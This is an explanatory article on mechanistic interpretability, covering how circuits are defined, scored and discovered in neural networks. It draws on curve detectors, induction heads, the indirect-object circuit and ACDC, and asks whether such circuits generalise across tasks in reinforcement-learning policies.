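# Circuits in trained neural network policies, and whether they generalise across tasks

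## What is a circuit in a policy, and what could it mean for one to generalise?

A policy is a neural network that controls an agent, such as a game player or a robot, by turning the agent's observations into actions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal parts to work out how it produces its behaviour. One of their central concepts is the circuit, a small part of a network that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. They developed the concept on image-recognition networks and language models. Most of what they know about circuits still comes from those networks, and they have studied policies much less.

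### A policy, by way of a small example

Many policies learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) studies one such agent in MiniGrid, a collection of simple simulated rooms laid out in squares. The agent sees only part of the room at a time and has to collect objects of one colour, which can be red, blue, purple or grey. Four extra inputs, one per colour, indicate the target colour, with a 1 for that colour and a 0 for each of the others, so one network handles four tasks.

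Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. The state is the situation the agent is in, here the position of the agent and of the objects. An action changes the state. A reward is a number that the environment gives in response, and the return is the sum of later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

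$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting a red object and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that reaches the object on its fourth step has a return of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, while one that takes ten steps has a return of about 0.39. Training pushes the agent towards high returns, so it favours short routes.

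The policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An agent that sees only part of the state uses its observation instead, plus any memory it has. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. A Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. The network that Liu and colleagues examined computes Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest one.

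### From network to circuit

Researchers usually divide a network into parts by treating it as a graph. The nodes are components, such as single neurons or the channels of a convolutional network, each of which applies one learned pattern detector across an image. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the nodes are often attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position. An edge runs from component A to component B wherever A's output feeds into B. In the fetching agent, the graph starts at the inputs for the visible squares and the four colours, passes through layers of hidden neurons and ends in one output per action.

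A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of those nodes and edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a set of components and interactions that together contribute to a behaviour. It should be sparse, because the whole network trivially accounts for everything the network does. It should also cause the behaviour, and the fact that a neuron is active whenever the agent turns left does not show that it causes the turn.

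A circuit is relative to a choice of behaviour, inputs, component size and ablation, so the fetching agent has no single circuit. The circuit that makes it head for red objects may have little in common with the one that makes it turn before it hits a wall. The inputs can be all rooms or only those where the red object is in view. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), a study of language models, allows a component, or node, to be anything from a whole module to a single neuron, and Liu and colleagues went down to individual weights.

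Ablation means overwriting a component's activation (its output on a given input) with something uninformative to see what changes. If the agent still fetches red objects after an analyst overwrites neuron 17, that neuron probably mattered little for that behaviour. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over some set of inputs, or its value on a different input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that using an average or a value from another input removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

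The choice of episodes (complete runs of the task) to average over can decide which neurons end up in the circuit. Suppose a neuron in the fetching agent encodes only the requested colour. If the analyst uses only episodes in which the request is red, the neuron's average is its value for red. Overwriting the neuron with that average changes nothing, so it is left out of the circuit. If the analyst mixes episodes with all four colours, the average doesn't represent any particular colour. Overwriting the neuron then removes the instruction, and the neuron looks indispensable. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task that a circuit has to perform. They also compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two used quite the same ablation method.

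### Scoring a circuit, and comparing two

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. To measure it, one ablates everything outside the circuit and records a score $m$. For the fetching agent $m$ could be the return, rescaled so that 0 is the worst achievable and 1 the best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula, with each score averaged over the inputs:

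$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit with the rest of the network ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. For example, if the full network scores 0.90, the circuit alone 0.70, and the fully ablated network 0.10, then faithfulness is $(0.70 - 0.10) / (0.90 - 0.10) = 0.75$.

A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own, and necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. Barez and colleagues measure both as ratios of raw scores. The circuit above has a sufficiency of 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. If the agent's score falls to 0.30 when the analyst ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.30/0.90, or 0.67. These ratios subtract no baseline, which matters especially for agents. An agent that acts at random will still collect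 some red objects, so an empty circuit scores 0.11 for sufficiency in this example, against 0 for faithfulness. The gap would be far wider in a small room full of red objects.

A circuit can easily be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour without being both. For example, if a network can locate red objects by either of two separate routes, each route is sufficient but neither is necessary. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which also studies language models, notes that a circuit is both if it contains every parameter that can affect the behaviour under some ablation, but such a circuit may be large. Barez and colleagues report that in practice a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. Their evidence is mostly from language models, but there is no obvious reason to expect circuits in policies to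 come closer to meeting all three criteria.

A circuit is minimal if no part of it can be removed without losing the behaviour. The fetching agent's circuit, for example, is not minimal if it includes a neuron that does nothing for red objects. Minimality also comes in degrees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes, among others, a weak version, in which at least one component is indispensable, a stronger version, in which no group of components can be removed, and the strongest version, in which no smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the network. All of these require a test for what counts as faithful. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which measures size as the circuit's share of the network's edges, observes that sparser circuits tend to be less faithful. Two analysts who balance size and faithfulness differently will therefore report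 different circuits for the same behaviour.

Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number found in either. If the circuit for red objects and the circuit for blue objects have 40 neurons each and share 30, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. Whether 0.6 is high depends on how big the circuits are relative to the network. Two circuits that each keep a fraction $p$ of the components at random overlap by about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.05 when $p$ is 0.1 but 0.82 when $p$ is 0.9, so a high overlap between two barely pruned networks is almost no evidence that the circuits are related.

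### Four senses of "generalise"

In the weakest sense, a circuit generalises if it works on other inputs from the same task. An analyst finds the circuit in rooms where the red object is in plain view, then tests whether it also produces the behaviour when the object is behind a wall. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may pass its tests on curated cases but compute differently, or incompletely, on other inputs that call for the same behaviour.

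A circuit may also generalise across tasks within one network. The agent may have a single fetching circuit that takes the colour as an input, or four circuits, one for each colour. A circuit may also generalise across training seeds (the random starting points of training runs), meaning that an agent trained again from different initial weights develops the same circuit for fetching red objects.

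The last sense is generalisation across environments. The rooms get larger, say, or the sensors or the physics change. Liu and colleagues themselves went from MiniGrid to HoloOcean, an underwater simulator in which a vehicle has to find particular sea creatures. Here it is important to know whether the weights stayed fixed. If engineers put the same trained network into a new environment, any change in the circuit comes from the new situations it meets. If they retrain the agent for the new environment, the weights and the surroundings have both changed, and a difference between the two circuits could come from either. (The border between new inputs and a new environment is blurry. A reasonable rule is to ask whether training covered the situation.)

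A circuit that generalises in one of these senses may not generalise in the others. For example, it could work for all four colours but not reappear in the next training run.

### The same components or the same algorithm

Across training seeds there is a complication, which is that components have no names. Take a network with one hidden layer, $y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Shuffle the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix $P$ and shuffle the outgoing weights to match:

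$$W_2 P^{\top} \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

The two networks compute the same function in the same way. But if the circuit occupied neurons 1 to 10 before the shuffle, it might occupy neurons 51 to 60 afterwards, and the Jaccard overlap by neuron number would be zero. Training from a new seed changes which neurons the circuit occupies at least as much as this shuffle does.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes up the same problem for attention heads, whose numbering within a layer is equally arbitrary, and asks what "the same circuit" could mean instead. He suggests five kinds of correspondence: the parts do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, stand in the same relation to other parts, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. They need not agree. In small language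 models with nine seeds each, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token appeared at about the same point in training whatever the seed, while their position in the network varied considerably more. (Trott measured where the heads attend, which is weaker evidence than an ablation.)

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) makes a related distinction between strong and weak forms of universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits on similar tasks. In the strong form the same circuits recur, while in the weak form only the underlying principles do, and each network implements them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The paper's small networks, trained on a family of algebra problems that includes clock arithmetic, fitted the weak form. They all used one general procedure, but its ingredients varied with the random seed.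 Judging that two networks run the same algorithm, though, requires a correct account of the algorithm. Barez and colleagues report that a later analysis found the paper's account incomplete and offered another, and that a third analysis found both inadequate.

The numbering problem does not arise within a single network with fixed weights, so one can compare the circuits for red and blue component by component. High overlap shows that the circuits share components, but it does not show that those components run the same computation, because the same neurons can compute different things on different inputs.

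### Why a policy is harder than a classifier

A policy's actions determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier handles each picture separately. If an ablation makes the fetching agent turn left where it would have gone straight, every later observation differs too, so the ablated and intact agents are no longer compared on the same inputs. One remedy is to replay recorded observations and check only whether the circuit picks the same actions as the full network. This understates how errors accumulate. A circuit that agrees with the full network on 99% of steps, with independent errors, gets through a hundred steps without deviating only about 37% of the time.

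Memory adds to the difficulty. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a grid world in which the agent picks up a key of any colour and must then find the lock of the same colour. The agent could move right because it picked up the blue key some time ago, and a circuit that covers only the moment of decision would miss whichever components stored the colour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) notes a similar limit in an older method, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced an output. They do not suit agents with memory or, in general, behaviour spread over many steps.

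Whether a circuit reproduces a policy's behaviour depends on whether we compare actions, Q-values or return. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an agent that avoids a collision by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15. Both actions earn the same reward, so a test that requires matching actions penalises a difference that doesn't matter. Requiring matching Q-values causes a similar problem, because adding the same constant to the Q-value of every action changes the numbers but not the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues selected weights by how well the reduced network matched the original Q-values, then judged the result by its return over whole episodes. Return is the better guide to whether the agent still does its job, but a change of method may not show up in it, since an agent may collect just as many red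 objects by a different route.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the comparison of seeds. Trott's language models all learned from the same text, but a reinforcement learning agent, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out, gathers its own data by exploring. Two fetching agents with different seeds explore different parts of the room early on and learn from different experience. Their circuits therefore have another reason to diverge, and agreement between them would be more impressive.

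### What depends on the answer

Mapping a circuit takes work, and engineers retrain policies and move them to new settings all the time. If circuits recur, a circuit found in a small network can help explain a larger one, and a monitor built on a known circuit can still work after an update. If they do not, Chughtai and colleagues argue, effort should shift from close study of toy networks to automated methods that can examine each network of real interest directly. Wrongly assuming that a circuit is stable is risky because the failure can easily go unnoticed. Suppose a team identifies and monitors the components that steer an underwater vehicle towards crabs in simulation, then retrains its policy or sends it into murkier water. The vehicle may still find crabs even though the monitored components no longer help steer it.

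## Why did work on vision and language models lead people to expect circuits that recur?

The expectation began with image classifiers. Barez and colleagues trace it to visualisations from 2014, which revealed that early layers of an image network called AlexNet detect edges while deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Six years later Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned observations like these into three general claims about neural networks:

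1. Networks are built from features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons, often just one neuron) that tracks some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality hypothesis as first stated.

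Olah and colleagues, all at the AI company OpenAI, called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive, and the third was badly wrong.

### Curve detectors

Their main example came from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its early layers contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and its response fades as the curve rotates away from that orientation.

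Each curve detector is connected to each neuron in the previous layer by a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity at a position with a positive weight excites the curve detector, and activity at a position with a negative weight inhibits it. When a cruder, earlier curve detector has the same orientation as a full one, the large positive weights between them lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The full detector therefore adds up evidence, at each point along the arc, for a short piece of curve running the right way. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. From one full detector to the next, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation.

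Two follow-up studies tested this account. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) labelled more than 800 images by hand and compared the labels with one neuron's activations. They also drew artificial curves of varying radius and orientation, some of which raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, using only what they had learned about the algorithm, and its curve neurons responded much like those in InceptionV1. This is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses nothing else to detect them. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

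Closer study also found flaws. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and that the ten neurons leave gaps in their coverage of orientations. *Double* curve detectors, which each respond to two orientations, partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more of the missing detectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Examining neurons one at a time had missed these detectors, so the original inventory was incomplete even for the network's best-studied family of features.

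Comparing circuits across networks is hard partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships. InceptionV1 also has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Two networks could therefore contain the same feature but spread it over their neurons differently.

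The evidence for universality was thin. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image networks with different architectures. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual object categories. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerned features, not circuits. They wrote that showing that a circuit recurs would require finding matching features in several layers of several networks, then showing that the same weights connect them. They had not done this, and systematic comparisons across training seeds came later.

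If universality did hold in its strongest form, they suggested, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it across models.

### Induction heads

The next case came from language models, where the meaning of "circuit" changed. The nodes of a circuit had been features, but researchers working on transformers began to use the outputs of whole components, such as attention heads, instead (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*).

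A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each position it keeps a running vector of information that every layer can read and add to. An attention head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position so far. It attends most strongly to the positions whose keys match the query, and copies information from them.

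Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found induction heads in very small transformers in 2021. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for them in larger ones. Suppose the text contains "Mrs Dursley", and some sentences later the model reaches "Mrs" again. Call "Mrs" A and "Dursley" B, and treat each as one token. The circuit completes the pattern A B ... A as follows:

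1. At B, a head in an early layer attends one position back. It writes into B's vector that the token before B was A.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query from the current token. The keys it compares this with carry information about the token *before* each position, thanks to the earlier head. The best match is therefore the position of B, whose preceding token was A.
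3. The induction head attends to B and copies it to the current position. This raises B's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability), so the model predicts B.

The rule works for any A and B, even in meaningless sequences. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. The circuit also produces a characteristic error when a familiar token is followed by something new. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models that had formed induction heads became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

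Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers of many sizes. In every series, models with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, they became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. The study measured this by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, at which point the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th (as a geometric average). One-layer models never showed this sudden improvement, as one would expect if it depends on an induction head reading the output of a head in an earlier layer.

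To go beyond this correlation, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. They blended each position's key $k_j$ with the key of the position before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier. Ablation supported the same conclusion, since removing the induction heads from small models without MLP blocks removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for the largest models and described that part of their case as correlational.

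This was the strongest reason yet to expect recurring circuits, since what looked like the same circuit appeared in many models. But Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their study compares sizes and architectures but not random seeds. Induction heads are also defined by their behaviour, so two networks can both have them but implement them with different circuits. In GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the researchers saw signs of a second way to build an induction head, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

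Later work has strengthened parts of the case. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on an artificial prediction task. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why training would repeatedly produce induction heads. They prove that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weights, and in experiments only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head. If the same is true of ordinary models, there are few paths their training can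 take, but the task and transformer were so simplified that this is very uncertain.

### The indirect-object circuit

Induction heads are a simple mechanism. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain a more complicated behaviour from start to finish in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In effect, it has to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

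Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at roughly 80%. The gap may be a matter of scoring, since 99.3% counts only the choice between the two names.)

They worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced a head's output with its value on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change travel only along chosen paths. This led them to 26 heads in seven groups:

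| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repeat by the induction mechanism |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
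| Negative name movers | 2 | Push *against* the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name mainly when the regular name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) pass on two pieces of information: which name to avoid, and where in the sentence it first occurred. By replacing the signals separately, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference is roughly

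$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it points to Mary's position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it carries "Mary". The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal. When both are reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

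The paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1% of the network, but this counts each head separately at every token position. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. When the researchers ablated all the heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. However, they left all the MLP blocks running, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP block after the first is removed. The 87% therefore depends heavily on MLP blocks that are not counted as part of the circuit.

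When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Eight backup heads compensated by helping to supply the name, though only four of them had closely resembled name movers before. The negative name movers also suppressed the name less. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

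Backups make circuits harder to compare. An analyst who judged the name movers by ablation alone would conclude that they barely matter, although they contribute most to the behaviour in the intact model. Analysts could also reasonably disagree about whether to list the backups. Two who differed only on that point would report circuits of 26 and 18 heads for this network, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.69. Faithfulness scores do not resolve the disagreement, because a smaller circuit without backups or negative name movers scored about as well as the full one. The full circuit was also incomplete. A search for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently found a gap as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

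The indirect-object circuit contains induction heads and previous-token heads, both already familiar from Anthropic's small models. But in this circuit the induction heads mostly supply a position for the S-inhibition heads to use, instead of copying the next token to the output. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, though some did not attend to the two names. Later researchers found that much of the indirect-object circuit was also used in a different task.

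### What these cases had that a policy lacks

All three cases suited the method unusually well. The inputs were short and had a fixed form, such as a patch of an image, a repeated string or a sentence from one of 15 templates. The output was a single neuron's activation or a single next token. Each case also had a clean contrast, such as a curve and its mirror image, or a sentence about "John" and "Mary" and the same sentence with three unrelated names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives much the same reasons for choosing the indirect-object task.

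Some of this carries over to a simple policy. The fetching agent in MiniGrid picks one action at a time, so the Q-value of turning left minus that of turning right can stand in for the logit difference. Changing the requested colour from red to blue while keeping the room the same gives as clean a contrast as swapping two names. A robot arm is less like the language cases, because it outputs several continuous numbers at once and there is often no single alternative action to subtract.

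Positions that stay fixed across inputs are harder to find for an agent. Wang and colleagues could average a head's activation "at the second John" because that position exists in every sentence. An agent may see a key five steps before it reaches the lock, or fifty, so there is no common position to average over. It is also harder to build a clean contrast between two inputs when the change goes beyond a labelled input. Moving a wall changes many parts of the observation at once, and an agent with memory may already have stored something that contradicts the edited scene.

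Many policies also have no attention heads, so they cannot contain induction heads in the form described here, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Curve detectors are a closer precedent for policies that take camera images as input. But InceptionV1 was trained to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog, and an agent that only has to tell red from blue may never need to detect curves.

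## How is a circuit found by changing activations?

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by overwriting one part of GPT-2 small after another and watching what happened to the scores of the two names. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked back at that study and several like it, and noticed that the researchers had all followed much the same routine:

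1. Choose a behaviour and a metric, which is a number that measures how strongly the network shows the behaviour.
2. Pair each input that brings out the behaviour (the clean input) with a similar input that does not (the corrupted input).
3. Patch. Run the network on the clean input, but overwrite one component or connection with the value it had on the corrupted input.
4. Score that component or connection by how far the metric moves.
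5. Prune whatever scores low, and check that the rest still produces the behaviour.

Before patching, the researcher also has to decide how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads or single neurons. These early choices still take human judgement, but several methods automate the patching, scoring and pruning. The methods differ mainly in how they get the scores. Researchers built and tested all of them on language models.

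### Clean and corrupted inputs

GPT-2 small usually continues the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. A suitable metric is the total probability of the numbers from 42 to 99 minus the total probability of the numbers from 00 to 41. For the corrupted input, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the first year to 1701, so the continuation no longer has to be above 41.

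As with ablation by averaging, the choice of inputs determines which components the search can find. For the indirect-object task, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The search then leaves out a head that only detects that the sentence contains names, even if the model needs that head to do the task.

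### Patching a component, an edge or a path

Activation patching takes three runs of the network. The first, on the corrupted input $x'$, saves every activation. The second, on the clean input $x$, gives the normal value of the metric $m$. The third repeats the clean run with one activation $e$ overwritten by its saved value $e'$. The effect is

$$\left|\, m(x \mid e \leftarrow e') - m(x) \,\right|$$

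and researchers usually average it over many pairs of inputs. Only the third run has to be repeated for each new component.

Patching a whole component changes everything downstream of it. Suppose neuron A feeds the output directly and also feeds neuron B, so that the metric is $A + 2B$ with $B = A$. A is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Patching the corrupted value into A lowers the metric from 3 to 0, but this doesn't show how much of the effect takes each route. Path patching separates the routes by changing what A passes along one and leaving the other alone. The metric falls by 1 if only the output receives the corrupted value of A, and by 2 if only B receives it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, credits Wang and colleagues with applying the technique to GPT-2 small and later researchers with generalising it to any number of paths.

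When the path is a single edge, this gives a precise way to test a whole circuit. A transformer component receives the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each edge contributes one term. Let $i_{uv}$ be 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Hanna and colleagues then set the input of $v$ to

$$\sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary network on the clean input. With no edges, it is the network on the corrupted input.

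Each component can feed into every later one, so the number of edges grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the components are attention heads and MLP blocks, which is too many to test by hand.

### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC. It starts with the whole network as the circuit $H$ and works backwards from the output:

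1. Take the last component that it has not yet processed.
2. Temporarily remove one of that component's incoming edges, by giving it its corrupted value.
3. Measure how much worse $H$ now matches the full network $G$.
4. If the match worsens by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next component.

The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. An edge goes if

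$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without edge}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

ACDC measures each edge's effect on the circuit left after all earlier removals, rather than on the intact network.

On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The threshold controls how many edges remain. When a small transformer had to complete the documentation of a Python function, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges, while 0.095 gave a circuit very similar to a 39-edge one that two researchers had proposed.

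The results also depend heavily on the other settings. ACDC did poorly on two tiny transformers with known algorithms when it patched in corrupted activations, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. The metric also matters. An early version of ACDC tried to maximise the logit difference on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and during one search the subgraphs scored from 1.5 to 5.0, ranging from well below the full model's score to well above it. A search that rewards a higher logit difference will also discard the negative name movers, since these lower it. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output, but ACDC still recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

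ACDC returns a list of edges, but a researcher must still work out what they do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies such methods to a language model without attention heads, calls this the major downside of automated discovery.

### A minimal circuit need not be unique

Suppose a policy's preference for turning left over turning right is

$$L = 3\max(a, b)$$

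where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two neurons. On the clean input $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.9, and on the corrupted input both are 0.

| Patched | $L$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0 |
| $a$ alone | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| $b$ alone | 3.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 3.0 |

An analyst now prunes as ACDC does, removing a component if doing so lowers $L$ by less than 0.5. If she tests $a$ first, removing it lowers $L$ by 0.3, so she removes it. Removing $b$ as well would lower $L$ by another 2.7, so she keeps $b$ and the circuit is $\{b\}$. If she tests $b$ first, removing it doesn't lower $L$, so she removes it. Removing $a$ as well would then lower $L$ by 3, so she keeps $a$ and the circuit is $\{a\}$.

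Both circuits are minimal, because neither can lose its only neuron. Both are also fairly faithful, since $\{a\}$ reproduces the whole preference and $\{b\}$ reproduces 90% of it. Yet their Jaccard overlap is zero, although they come from the same network, inputs and threshold. A minimal circuit may therefore not be unique, and two circuits with no neurons in common do not necessarily show that the network works in two different ways. If an analyst finds $\{a\}$ for red objects and $\{b\}$ for blue ones, she should rule out the possibility that the search happened to pick different neurons before concluding that the agent treats the colours differently.

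A lower threshold only partly helps. At 0.2, both orders return $\{a\}$, because the effect of removing $a$ now exceeds the threshold. But $b$ never appears, so the circuit doesn't show that $a$ has a backup. If $a$ and $b$ were both exactly 1, the circuit would depend on the order of testing at any threshold below 3. Scoring each neuron separately on the intact network is worse, because both effects fall below 0.5 and the circuit is empty. Testing neurons in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but the edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs.

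Conmy and colleagues encountered the same problem. They built a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output, as in an OR gate. ACDC pruned the first head it tested and kept the second. They also report that the order of testing affected the results on one induction task in a real model. The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups also resemble $a$ and $b$, though less closely.

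### Estimating every edge at once

Activation patching and ACDC have to run the network again for every edge they test. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching, which uses gradients. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is how fast the metric changes when that activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the gradients for all activations. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations estimates how much patching that activation would change the metric.

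Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v\, m(x)$$

where $\nabla_v\, m(x)$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean run. The analyst ranks the edges by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and keeps the highest.

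The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activations, which it may not. In the example above, the gradient of $L$ is 3 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so attribution patching predicts that patching $a$ will lower $L$ by 3. The actual drop is 0.3, because $b$ takes over once $a$ falls below 0.9, and the gradient doesn't reflect this. Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a real model. On the Python task, attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large as those effects.

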